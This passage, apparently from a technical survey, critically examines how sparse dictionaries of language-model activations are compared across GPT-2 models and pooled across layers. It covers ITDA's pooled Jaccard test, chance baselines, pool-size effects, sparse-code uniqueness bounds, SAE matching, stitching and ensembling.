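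Leask and colleagues also tracked how the labels changed during training in three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They built dictionaries every 10,000 training steps for every layer except the last, and compared each with the dictionary for the same layer at the end of training. For the first two layers, the Jaccard similarity reached 1 during the last third of training, so later checkpoints selected exactly the same labels as the final model. No other layer settled like this, and labels in deeper layers were still changing more towards the end. Earlier studies using SVCCA and CKA also found that early layers settle first, which is some evidence that the labels reflect the model's representations. The result for the first two layers also shows that the Jaccard similarity can reach 1 when the representations stop changing.

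### Pooling the layers

For the whole-model test, Leask and colleagues took the union of the dictionaries from all the layers of a model:

$$D_0 = \bigcup_{i} D_{0,i}$$

where $D_{0,i}$ is the dictionary for layer $i$ of model 0. They computed the Jaccard similarity between the pools of different models and checked whether it could tell GPT-2 small from GPT-2 medium.

A label consists of a prompt and a token, so the union doesn't record which layer an atom came from. If the same token qualifies at layers 3 and 9, the two atoms are different vectors, but their shared label counts only once. Two pools can therefore be more similar than the per-layer dictionaries they combine. Suppose model A's labels are {a, b} at its first layer and {c, d} at its second, while model B's are {a, c} and {b, d}. The similarity is 1/3 at each layer, but the pools are identical.

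Ten models form 20 pairs with the same architecture and 25 pairs with different ones. The similarities fell into two separate ranges:

| Pair | Jaccard similarity | Shared part of each pool, if the pools are equal in size |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 0.56 to 0.59 | 72% to 74% |
| Small and medium | 0.46 to 0.47 | 63% to 64% |

The last column is a conversion. If two pools have $N$ labels each and share $s$ of them, the union has $2N - s$ labels, so $S = s/(2N - s)$, and the shared part of each pool is

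$$\frac{s}{N} = \frac{2S}{1 + S}.$$

For a similarity of 0.56, this gives 1.12/1.56, or about 72%. The assumption that the pools are equal in size is least likely to hold for the mixed pairs, because GPT-2 medium's pool covers twice as many layers as GPT-2 small's. If the medium model's pool had 1.5 times as many labels, a similarity of 0.46 would mean the pools shared 79% of the smaller one's labels and 53% of the larger one's.

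Any cut-off between 0.47 and 0.56 separates the two kinds of pair perfectly, so the pools can distinguish the architectures. The difference is moderate, though. On the equal-size reading, the shared part is about 73% when only the random seed changes and about 64% when the architecture changes. A new seed alone therefore leaves more than a quarter of each pool without a counterpart in the other.

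ITDA is the only method with a score on this task. According to the paper, using CKA or SVCCA on whole models would mean joining every layer's activations into one vector, with 24,576 numbers per token for GPT-2 medium, which would take substantial compute. The pooled test therefore shows that ITDA works but, unlike the layer-matching test, not that it outperforms other methods.

Leask and colleagues call this experiment a brief test and describe it in a few short paragraphs. They conclude that the dictionaries "do track the difference between the models", and that using ITDA to find differences between models may deserve further research. They do not return to whether the pools are universal descriptions, either in those paragraphs or in the paper's closing discussion. They also do not report how well a pool reconstructs activations, or whether a model still works when the pool's reconstructions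 replace its activations.

They also report the similarities without the sizes of the pools, the error threshold or the number of tokens that the dictionaries drew on, which makes the figures much harder to interpret. With a threshold close to zero, nearly every activation would qualify, nearly every label would be in every pool, and all the similarities would approach 1 regardless of the models. A similarity of 0.56 therefore depends partly on the settings, and comparing it with 0.47 is more informative than either number alone.

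No replication of the pooled test appears to have been published. Shabalin and colleagues used ITDA on single layers of one image model and didn't pool the results. Repeating the GPT-2 experiment should be fairly easy, since the ITDA code and the ten Stanford models are public. At 8 minutes per dictionary, all 60 dictionaries for the five GPT-2 small models would take about eight hours.

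## What does the GPT-2 result establish?

The result shows that the pooled dictionaries of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium differ consistently, not that either pool describes its model. Leask and colleagues asked whether a pool was a universal description, but they tested whether pools could separate the two architectures. Pools could do this while leaving out most of what their models represent.

### Telling models apart without describing them

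A property can identify a model without describing its representations. For example, the number of layers perfectly separates GPT-2 small, which has 12, from GPT-2 medium, which has 24, but it doesn't describe the representations of either model.

The test uses very little of the information in a pool of atoms, even though the pool is much richer than a layer count. Suppose we toss a coin for every token in the text and delete the labels of the tokens that come up tails, using the same tosses for every model. The numbers of shared labels and distinct labels both roughly halve, so the Jaccard similarity hardly changes. Search engines have used the same fact to find near-duplicate web pages from small samples of their contents.

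Much smaller samples would do. If two thinned pools have $n$ distinct labels between them, the sampling error in their similarity $S$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n}}.$$

For $n$ = 2,500 this is about 0.01, and the gap between the two kinds of pair, from 0.47 to 0.56, is nine times as large. If two full pools had 100,000 distinct labels between them, a random 2.5% of those labels would almost always be enough to tell the architectures apart. Deleting the other 97.5% of the atoms would probably ruin the reconstructions, because most of them were added when the existing atoms reconstructed an activation badly. The full pool and the remaining 2.5% would both pass the test, so passing it can't show that nothing is missing.

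Using different coin tosses for each model would lower the similarity scores but not eliminate the difference between them. With pools of equal size, a score of 0.56 would fall to about 0.22 and a score of 0.47 to about 0.19, a difference that is still easy to detect in large pools.

The result isn't evidence against completeness either. Quite a few labels don't match between two instances of the same architecture, but dictionaries with different labels can reconstruct activations equally well, as they did in the earlier example where only the order of the text changed. A negative result would have been more informative. If every pair had scored the same, the labels would have seemed to depend mainly on the text, and it would have been hard to see how they could describe a particular model. The positive result removes that worry, but we would expect roughly the same result whether the pool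 was complete or very incomplete.

Leask and colleagues conclude only that the dictionaries track the difference between the models and that the approach may deserve further research. Their abstract likewise presents ITDA as a way to compare models and makes no claim about describing a whole one. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the dictionaries track a difference in what the models represent or just in how many labels their pools contain.

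### The effect of pool size

GPT-2 medium probably has the larger pool because it has twice as many layers. The growth rule may add to the difference, because its error threshold is fixed. If one model's activations are longer vectors, their errors will tend to be larger, and more of them will exceed the threshold.

A difference in size lowers the Jaccard similarity even when the larger pool has plenty in common with the smaller one. The numbers here are invented to illustrate this:

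| Pair | Labels in the two pools | Shared labels | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and small | 100 and 100 | 73 | 73/127 = 0.575 |
| Medium and medium | 130 and 130 | 95 | 95/165 = 0.576 |
| Small and medium | 100 and 130 | 73 | 73/157 = 0.465 |

All three similarities fall within the reported ranges. But a small model's pool shares 73 labels with a medium model's pool, the same number it shares with another small model's pool.

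A simple process could produce these numbers. Suppose that 137 tokens are hard to reconstruct in GPT-2 small, and that each instance's pool includes a random 73% of them, or 100 labels. Suppose also that the same 137 tokens and another 41 are hard in GPT-2 medium, and that each pool again includes a random 73%, or 130 labels. This gives all the overlaps in the table. The architectures would then differ only in the 41 extra tokens, which could come from a real difference in the representations, from the additional layers, or from the choice of threshold. And if the pools did differ in size by 30%, counting the labels would be enough to separate the architectures, without comparing the labels themselves.

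Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the species living in two places. As *Hill-based dissimilarity indices and null models for analysis of microbial community assembly* explains, a larger habitat tends to contain more kinds of microbe, so it will look very different from a smaller one even if both favour the same kinds. One remedy is to split the dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, into two parts. *Maximizing regional biodiversity requires a mosaic of protection levels* uses a split that can be written as

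$$\frac{b+c}{a+b+c} = \underbrace{\frac{2b}{a+2b}}_{\text{turnover}} + \underbrace{\frac{c-b}{a+b+c}\cdot\frac{a}{a+2b}}_{\text{nestedness}},$$

where $a$ is the number of shared items, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers found in only one set, with $b$ the smaller of the two. Turnover measures how far the sets replace one another's items, and nestedness measures the effect of one set simply having more.

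In the invented example, two small pools have $a$ = 73 and $b$ = $c$ = 27, so their dissimilarity of 0.425 is all turnover. For a small and a medium pool, $a$ = 73, $b$ = 27 and $c$ = 57. Turnover is again 0.425, so the additional dissimilarity of 0.110 comes entirely from nestedness.

The published scores don't show whether the architectures favour different tokens, but the sizes of the pools would. If all the pools have the same number of labels, the gap comes entirely from some labels being replaced by others, and the architectures do favour different tokens. At the other extreme, if GPT-2 medium's pool is 2.15 times as large as GPT-2 small's, a similarity of 0.465 means that it contains all of the smaller pool's labels.

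### How much overlap would chance produce?

Pooling also raises the similarity that completely unrelated dictionaries would have. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods*, worked out the chance level for ecologists who want to know whether two species share more sites than they would by accident. If each item is in the first set with probability $p_1$ and in the second with probability $p_2$, independently, the expected Jaccard similarity is

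$$E = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that every layer picks 5% of the candidate tokens at random. The expected similarity between two single layers is then 0.026. But a token enters the pool if any layer picks it, so a pool over $L$ layers contains a fraction $1 - 0.95^L$ of the candidates. That is 46% for 12 layers and 71% for 24.

| Pair | Expected similarity if layers pick at random | Observed similarity |
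|---|---|---|
| Small and small | 0.30 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
| Medium and medium | 0.55 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
| Small and medium | 0.39 | 0.46 to 0.47 |

Two medium pools would score almost as high as the real ones even if the models had nothing in common, because 24 random draws cover most of the text.

Still, pure chance can't explain the GPT-2 result, because the observed similarities for the two architectures lie in one narrow band and random picking would put them far apart. Changing the 5% selection rate doesn't remove this gap. If each layer picked about 10.3% of the tokens, two small pools would score the required 0.575, but two medium pools would score 0.86.

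In fact, no choice of percentages works. The formula can be rearranged as

$$\frac{1}{E} = \frac{1}{p_1} + \frac{1}{p_2} - 1,$$

which means that $1/E$ for a mixed pair is exactly halfway between its values for the two kinds of same-architecture pair. The expected similarity of a mixed pair must therefore lie between the other two. The observed mixed similarities lie below both, so the choice of labels must depend on something that the random model leaves out. That could be the way each architecture represents the text, or it could be the process in the size example, where some tokens are hard for both architectures and others are hard only for GPT-2 medium.

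Chance may still account for much of each score. Chung and colleagues suggest subtracting the similarity expected by chance from the observed similarity. For two pools with a similarity of 0.575, this leaves 0.55 if each pool covers 5% of the candidate tokens, 0.28 if each covers 46%, and nothing if each covers 73%. We can't tell which of these is closest to the truth without knowing the number of candidate tokens.

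This sort of correction has already changed conclusions about neural networks. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) re-examined the claim that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. They found that wider networks can score higher on some standard similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated, and that deeper networks score higher when researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the inputs so that the activations no longer corresponded, and computed the final score each time. After the correction, the apparent convergence on global measures largely disappeared, although the networks still agreed substantially on which inputs are close neighbours.

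Adding layers affects a union of labels similarly to a maximum over layer pairs, because each extra layer gives a token another chance to be included. The lesson from Gröger and colleagues is to compute the chance level for the pooled score itself, since the chance level for a single layer can be many times lower.

Some recent work on language models supplies a baseline. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026), for example, derives the Jaccard similarity expected between randomly chosen sets of parameters. Scores reported without a baseline are hard to interpret. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, for instance, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared when the atoms of two models' SAEs were active. They matched each of 12,288 atoms from one model with the most similar of 32,768 from the other, and described 99.98% of them as strongly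 aligned because the similarity was above 0.35. The highest similarity was only 0.41. Two unrelated atoms would reach 0.35 by chance if each were active on 52% of tokens, and taking the best of 32,768 candidates raises the score further. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline and recommend building one from random pairs.

### What a union of labels throws away

Atoms that a token contributes at different layers share a label, so the union merges them. In the illustration with random picks of 5%, this would remove 23% of GPT-2 small's atoms and 41% of GPT-2 medium's. The real losses could well be greater, because neighbouring layers share much of their content and the same tokens are likely to be hard at each of them.

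The union also has no order. Assigning GPT-2 small's 12 dictionaries to its layers in reverse would produce the same pool. This is odd for a description of a whole model, especially since the layer-matching test worked because the choice of labels changes with depth. Pooling discards that information about depth before the whole-model comparison begins.

The pool's labels also can't replace its vectors. Given a label, we can rerun the model on the prompt and read an activation for that token, but the label doesn't specify which of the 12 or 24 layers to read.

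The comparison could keep more of this information. One option is to count how many layers select each token in each model, then divide the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. A token selected at one layer in the first model and at four in the second would then count as a partial match (1 out of 4), whereas the plain union treats it as a perfect match. Another option is to keep the layer number in the label, but this requires a rule for pairing 12 layers with 24.

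Leask and colleagues did not rebuild any activation from a pool, so the experiment also provides no direct evidence about reconstruction or the model's behaviour.

### Two architectures and ten models

The ten models form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent evidence because each model appears in nine of them. One unusual model would shift all nine of its scores. *Predicting temporal variation in zooplankton beta diversity is challenging* mentions the same problem in ecology as a reason to use a single measure for all sites together instead of averaging over pairs.

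The dependence between pairs makes the evidence much weaker. There are about three trillion ways to choose which 20 of the 45 pairs score highest, so if the pairs were independent, perfect separation would almost never happen by chance. It is fairer to shuffle the models. There are 126 ways to split ten models into two groups of five, and only the split by architecture puts all of the high-scoring pairs inside the groups. If architecture had nothing to do with the scores, this would happen about 0.8% of the time, so the result is still good evidence that the pools of these two architectures differ.

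Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much uncertainty five training runs can leave in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* They trained five SAEs from different random seeds on a tiny language model, and found that the SAEs disagreed slightly more on stories about families than on stories about animals, by about 0.026 on their scale. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.023 to 0.030 when it allowed only for the choice of stories. When they estimated the variation between seeds by leaving out one SAE at a time, the interval was nearly three times as wide, from 0.016 to 0.037. The difference was still clear in that model, but in a separate analysis of three larger models, including GPT-2 small, with ten seeds each, the intervals all included zero.

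The GPT-2 test has a similar limit. It compares only two architectures, however many instances of each it includes, and they differ in depth, width and number of parameters. Any of these could affect which tokens enter the pool, and a single comparison can't separate their effects. It also can't show whether the similarity falls steadily as models become more different, as one would want from a measure that tracks differences.

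### Which controls would help?

Most of the missing controls are cheap, and several could reuse the original dictionaries.

| Control | Procedure | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size-matched pools | Adjust the error thresholds until every pool has the same number of labels | Does the gap survive when size can't explain it? |
| Single-layer baselines | Repeat the comparison with one layer's dictionary from each model | Does pooling help to separate the architectures at all? |
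| Random subsets | Keep 50%, 10% and 1% of the labels, then measure both separation and reconstruction | How few atoms are enough to pass the test? |
| Shuffled labels | Randomly reassign each model's labels among the candidate tokens | How similar would unrelated pools of these sizes be? |
| More model sizes | Vary depth and width separately | Which difference between the models lowers the similarity? |

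Adjusting the thresholds is a better way to match the pool sizes than deleting labels at random from the larger pool, which would also remove shared labels. In the invented example, randomly cutting the medium pool from 130 labels to 100 would reduce its similarity to the small pool from 0.465 to about 0.39, making the architectures look less alike. Pooling only every second layer of GPT-2 medium would also be useful, because it would give both architectures 12 dictionaries.

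Shuffling each layer's labels separately creates a similar problem, because a token that several layers had selected will usually be replaced by several different tokens, and the pool will grow. Applying the same shuffle to all the layers of a model keeps the pool's size and the overlap between its layers, and breaks only the correspondence with other models. A stricter version would exchange labels only between tokens of similar frequency and position, to show whether the pools have more in common than those two factors explain. Rare words, for instance, might be hard to reconstruct in any language model.

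The Stanford models come in only two sizes, so separating depth from width requires another family. Pythia is a good choice because Leask and colleagues have built ITDA dictionaries for some of its smaller models. Its 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models both have 24 layers but differ in width. Its 1-billion-parameter model is as wide as the 1.4-billion one but has only 16 layers.

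## Can dictionaries from several layers be merged into one that works?

Atoms from several layers are easy to put into one dictionary, which can in principle reconstruct every layer. Finding good codes with it is harder, and nobody seems to have measured how well a dictionary pooled over all of a model's layers reconstructs activations. The GPT-2 test pooled only labels, but reconstructing an activation requires the vectors themselves and a rule for choosing their coefficients.

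### Placing all the atoms side by side

The simplest pool keeps every atom. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner et al., 2024) studied 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 atoms. Together, these make a pool of 294,912 atoms, each a vector of 768 numbers.

One way to get codes from this pool is to encode each layer with only the encoder trained for that layer. The pool then does exactly as well as the separate dictionaries, because it just stores them together.

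Another way is to run several encoders on the same activation and combine the results. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a weighted sum of SAE reconstructions is the same as a single reconstruction from all the atoms side by side:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\, \hat{x}_j = \sum_j \sum_i (\alpha_j f_{j,i})\, d_{j,i} + \sum_j \alpha_j b_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight of SAE $j$, $f_{j,i}$ and $d_{j,i}$ are its coefficients and atoms, and $b_j$ is its decoder's offset. If two SAEs both reconstruct an activation perfectly and each has a weight of 1, their sum is twice the activation, an error as large as returning zero would give. Weights of 1/2 fix this, but the code is still twice as long as it needs to be. Gadgil and colleagues combined only SAEs from the same layer. Combining SAEs from different layers adds another problem, because each SAE learns an offset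 that suits its own layer, and the average of these offsets may not suit any layer.

We can also ignore the encoders and search the whole pool with matching pursuit. But this search is greedy, so extra atoms can make its codes worse. With the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), it reconstructs the activation (1, 1) exactly in two steps. If we add the atom (0.6, 0.8), the search picks that atom first and still has a squared error of 0.0144 after two steps.

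### Activations change with depth

Activations in the residual stream tend to get longer from layer to layer. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) found in *Mechanistic Permutability* that the thresholds of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 grow too. Using an encoder at a layer it wasn't trained on is therefore risky. For example, if an atom has a threshold of 5 at a layer where activations have a typical length of 50, slight overlap with unrelated features could activate it at a layer where the typical length is 500. Matching pursuit has no such thresholds, and its coefficients grow with the activation.

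A change of direction is harder to correct. Balcells and colleagues point out that the model may represent the same feature in a slightly different direction at each layer. If the direction turns by 45 degrees between layers 3 and 9, the layer 3 atom can account for at most half of the feature's squared length at layer 9. The pool then also needs the layer 9 atom for the same feature.

### Near-duplicates make codes ambiguous

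When a direction hardly changes from layer to layer, the pool contains several near-copies of the same atom. Suppose two layers have atoms for panic with a cosine similarity of 0.95, and an activation lies along one of them. The other atom alone reconstructs it with an error of about 10% of its squared length, and an equal mix of the two has an error of 2.5%. Because real codes are approximate, small differences between activations could determine which copy appears in the code. A reader might mistake a switch between copies for a change in what the model represents.

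A classical result says when a code is guaranteed to be unique. Let $c$ be the largest cosine similarity between any two atoms, ignoring its sign. If an activation has an exact code with $k$ atoms, no other code that short can reproduce it as long as

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{c}\right).$$

To prove this, suppose an activation has two different codes that use $m$ atoms between them. Subtracting one code from the other gives a weighted sum of at most $m$ atoms that equals zero. Take the dot product of this sum with the atom that has the largest weight, $a$. That atom contributes $a$, and each of the others can cancel at most $c$ times $a$. They can cancel all of it only if $(m-1)c \ge 1$, so $m$ must be at least $1 + 1/c$. Two different codes for the same activation therefore can't both use fewer than half that many atoms.

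Donoho and Elad published this result for general dictionaries in 2003. *Sparse representations in unions of bases* (Gribonval and Nielsen, 2003) also derives uniqueness conditions for general dictionaries and studies dictionaries that combine several bases, which is close to merging dictionaries from several layers.

| Largest cosine similarity | Bound | Longest code guaranteed unique |
|---|---|---|
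| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1 atom |
| 0.3 | 2.17 | 2 atoms |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 5 atoms |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 50 atoms |

If a pair of atoms puts $c$ at 0.95, the guarantee covers only codes of one atom, which makes it useless for real dictionaries. But the guarantee is for the worst case. A single pair of near-duplicates sets $c$ for the whole pool, even though most activations may never involve that pair. Many longer codes will still be unique.

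Single-layer dictionaries don't meet the condition either. With 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine similarity between any two must be at least about 0.0355, so even a perfectly spread dictionary would have a guarantee for at most 14 atoms active at once. SAEs for GPT-2 small often use around 40. For 294,912 directions the minimum is only slightly higher, at 0.0360, so near-copies weaken a pool's guarantee far more than the number of atoms does.

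Feuer and Nemirovsky (2003) give a better bound for the special case of a pool of two dictionaries, each with perpendicular atoms. A code is unique if it has fewer than $1/M$ atoms, where $M$ is the largest cosine similarity between an atom from one dictionary and an atom from the other. When $M$ is 0.1, this allows nine atoms instead of five, but when $M$ is 0.95, it still allows only one. Shen (2021), in *An Open Problem on Sparse Representations in Unions of Bases*, proves that two bounds of this type are tight for unions of such dictionaries, so some pools are as ambiguous as the bounds permit.

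### Merging the near-duplicates

An obvious remedy is to merge atoms that point in nearly the same direction:

1. Scale every atom to length 1.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair.
3. Link the pairs above a threshold.
4. Replace each linked group with one atom, such as the group's average.
5. Compute new codes, because the old encoders no longer fit the atoms.

A lower similarity threshold removes more atoms but allows less accurate merges. When two atoms with similarity $c$ are replaced by their average direction, the new atom fails to capture a fraction $(1-c)/2$ of each one's squared length. This is 2.5% at a similarity of 0.95 and 15% at 0.7. Merging at 0.7 also doesn't restore a useful guarantee that sparse codes are unique, because even for codes that use only two atoms, the guarantee requires every remaining similarity to be below 1/3.

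Links can also form chains. A cosine similarity of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees. If a feature's direction turned by that much at every layer, its atoms five layers apart would be roughly perpendicular, yet the links would put them all in one group. Their average would be a poor substitute for the atoms at either end. We could require every pair in a group to pass the threshold, but we would then keep more atoms.

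Merging by cosine removes repeated directions but misses most other relationships between layers. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) removed the contribution of one MLP atom at a time in Pythia-160M and checked whether a later atom's coefficient changed by at least two standard deviations. They found 38,125 of these strong effects, each involving an MLP atom, an earlier residual-stream atom and a later one. In 88.0% of them, neither of the other two atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the later atom. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 53.6%. One atom can influence another without being a copy of it, so merging may still find the duplicates, but the merged pool would reveal little about how one layer's atoms give rise to the next layer's.

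### Matching atoms one to one

Instead of merging atoms, Balagansky and colleagues pair them up. Their method, SAE Match, assumes that two layers have much the same atoms in a different order. It looks for the reordering $\pi$ that makes the paired atoms as close as possible overall:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \left\lVert d_i^{A} - d_{\pi(i)}^{B} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $d_i^A$ is an atom at layer $A$, and $d_{\pi(i)}^B$ is its partner at layer $B$. The full method also compares encoder weights, though using decoder atoms alone worked about as well. Choosing the pairing $\pi$ is a standard assignment problem, like giving each of several workers a different job at the lowest total cost.

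The method doesn't always pair an atom with its closest counterpart. Suppose atom 1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with candidates A and B, and atom 2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1 with the same two. Pairing atom 1 with A would leave atom 2 with B, at a similarity of 0.1. The method instead pairs atom 1 with B and atom 2 with A. It also pairs every atom with something, including atoms that have no real counterpart.

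Before matching, Balagansky and colleagues adjust for the growth of activations. They multiply each decoder atom by its JumpReLU threshold and divide the corresponding encoder weights by the same number. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes each atom's length reflect the scale of its layer. A language model compared written descriptions of the paired atoms and rated the matches better with this adjustment than without it.

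*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares atoms by the tokens on which they are most active, rather than by their directions. It weights each token by the atom's coefficient there. To compare atoms from two layers, it represents all these tokens by their activations at one of the layers. Each atom is then a weighted set of points in the same space, and the distance between two atoms is the least work needed to turn one set into the other, where work is weight times distance moved.

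If one atom has 70% of its weight on "cat" and 30% on "dog", and another has 70% on "cat" and 30% on "puppy", only the 30% has to move from "dog" to "puppy" to turn the first into the second. If the activations for "dog" and "puppy" are 0.5 apart, the distance between the atoms is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Two atoms can therefore match without responding to any of the same words, if their words have similar activations. Multiplying all of an atom's coefficients by ten doesn't change the distance, because only their proportions count.

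Cao and colleagues compared this method with SAE Match and with choosing the atom that has the highest cosine similarity. A language model judged 100 sampled matches in each setting, and the table gives the percentage it considered similar in meaning.

| Layers | Optimal transport | Highest cosine | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
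| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% |

With only 100 matches, a percentage near 60 has a sampling error of about 5 points, so optimal transport has no clear lead over cosine for neighbouring GPT-2 layers. Its lead on Gemma is much too large to be sampling error. The GPT-2 dictionaries cover the residual stream, which carries directions forward, while the Gemma ones cover MLP outputs. MLPs in different layers need not use the same direction for similar features, which may be why the two methods that compare directions do so badly on Gemma.

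This success is of limited use for pooling. Matching atoms could help someone organize a pool, but it wouldn't make the pool smaller, because no single vector can replace two atoms that mean the same thing but point in different directions.

Cao and colleagues also replaced atoms with their matches from the other layer and measured reconstruction, but the scores hardly differed between methods. For GPT-2 layers 5 and 6, optimal transport explained 98.66% of the variance, and a baseline explained 98.63% even though the judge accepted only 8.6% of its matches. Since bad matches score almost as well as good ones, this test can't establish that well-matched atoms are interchangeable.

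### How much do neighbouring layers repeat each other?

Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and correlated the coefficients of atoms in adjacent layers. They counted an atom as passed through if its correlation with some atom in the next layer was at least 0.95. They chose this threshold by checking whether pairs of atoms seemed to mean the same thing. For example, an atom for panic had a close counterpart at each of the first several layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 from one layer to the next.

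Such atoms take up space in the next dictionary without adding information, but they are a minority. More than half of the atoms appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. The atoms that disappeared did not show up in the reconstruction error of the next layer's SAE, as they would have if that SAE had failed to capture them.

If half of the atoms at each of the 11 later layers were new, merging the rest would reduce the pool from 294,912 atoms to about 160,000. If 80% were new, about 241,000 would remain. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes separate SAEs for learning redundant features, which is one motive for training a single dictionary across layers.

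Balagansky and colleagues found the opposite trend in Gemma 2. Almost none of the matched atoms had the same meaning in the early layers, and the share that did began to rise only after layer 10. When matching started at layer 10, 12 or 20, the similarity of matched atoms declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

The poor matches in early layers may be due more to the dictionaries than to the model. The average code length varied between 59 and 141 atoms over the first six layers, but stayed between 68 and 83 from layer 5 until just before the last. When the researchers chose dictionaries with more even code lengths, the matched atoms reconstructed activations noticeably better. The measures also differ: Balcells and colleagues compared when atoms are active, while the Gemma result relies on short written descriptions. It is therefore unclear whether early or late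 layers generally have more in common.

### Does adding atoms improve reconstruction?

The closest test of whether extra atoms help is SAE stitching, which Leask and colleagues used in their work on canonical units. It adds atoms from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Their eight SAEs were all for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and had between 768 and 98,304 atoms.

Each atom in the larger SAE was classified by its highest cosine similarity with any atom in the smaller one. Atoms below 0.7 counted as novel, and atoms above 0.7 counted as versions of atoms the smaller SAE already had. The atoms were then added to the smaller SAE one at a time, keeping the coefficients from the larger SAE's encoder. Novel atoms mostly reduced the reconstruction error, while the others mostly increased it.

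The increase comes from double counting. If an activation is 2 units along one atom and the smaller SAE reconstructs it perfectly, an identical atom from the larger SAE adds another 2 units, so the output is twice what it should be. Leask and colleagues avoided this by swapping similar atoms instead of adding them. They linked atoms whose similarity was above the threshold and replaced each linked group from the smaller SAE with its counterpart from the larger one.

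An atom for "make sure" is an example of a novel atom. It came from the SAE with 1,536 atoms, and its nearest neighbours in the 768-atom SAE had similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's mean squared error rose from 2.70 when this atom was inactive to 3.29 when it was active. The larger SAE's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

Leask and colleagues moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 atoms to one of 12,288 by adding the novel atoms and then swapping the others. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average. Adding atoms also made the codes longer, which explains some of the improvement, but swapping usually made them shorter. The smaller dictionaries were therefore missing something, although this doesn't show whether any dictionary is a unique list of features.

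Stitching shows that atoms from separate dictionaries can work together if near-duplicates don't count twice, which is encouraging for pools. But the larger SAE had trained on activations from the same layer as the smaller one. An atom from layer 2 may describe something that the model no longer represents at layer 8, and it would then add nothing useful to the layer 8 dictionary.

Gadgil and colleagues combined whole SAEs, again within one layer. In one approach, they trained eight SAEs from different random starts and averaged the reconstructions. In the other, called boosting, each new SAE learned to reconstruct what the earlier ones had left over. They compared both with a single larger SAE that had as many atoms as all eight together. The scores are fractions of variance explained:

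| Model | One SAE | One larger SAE | Eight averaged | Eight boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.906 | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| GELU-1L, a one-layer model | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |

Boosting did best every time. Averaging beat a single SAE, but it did worse than the larger SAE on two of the three models. It did better on Gemma, but that comparison isn't quite fair because the averaged ensemble used longer codes. Gadgil and colleagues matched the larger SAE's code length to the boosted ensemble's because they found it impractical to match the averaged ensemble's.

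The averaged ensembles were also worse than single SAEs at removing one concept without affecting others, and a pool over layers probably would be too. One SAEBench test removes the atoms for a concept and checks whether this disrupts a classifier for that concept without disrupting classifiers for others. On Gemma 2 2B, a single SAE scored 0.096, the boosted ensemble 0.117, and the averaged ensemble only 0.016. The averaged ensemble also did worst on both Pythia models, probably because it contains several copies of many atoms, so removing a few leaves the concept largely intact.

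The results suggest that training dictionaries to complement one another works better than pooling separately trained ones. Across layers, this could mean training the layer 6 dictionary only on what the layer 5 atoms fail to reconstruct.

### The missing test of a full pool

Balagansky and colleagues came closest to using a dictionary pooled across layers, with atoms from two adjacent layers of Gemma 2. They computed a code at one layer and used it to reconstruct the activation at the next. To do this, they replaced each atom that had a close match in the next layer with that match and left the others unchanged. Reconstruction was generally better when they replaced only the atoms with the closest matches. In a related test, they replaced every atom with its match. From about layer 10 onwards, this worked about as well as reusing the earlier layer's reconstruction unchanged, and before that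 it worked worse. Using the next layer's atoms therefore did not clearly improve accuracy.

No published study appears to have measured reconstruction with the atoms of all of a model's layers. A test on GPT-2 small could reconstruct each layer's activations from that layer's dictionary and from the full pool, using the same number of atoms each time. The pool would also have to beat a single-layer dictionary of its own size before anyone could credit the improvement to the other layers, because extra atoms help whichever layer they come from. In Leask and colleagues' SAEs for layer 8, increasing the dictionary from 12,288 to 98,304 atoms reduced the mean squared error by 22%, from 1.46 to 1.14, with the same average code length of 43.9 atoms.

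## How can dictionaries from models of different sizes be compared?

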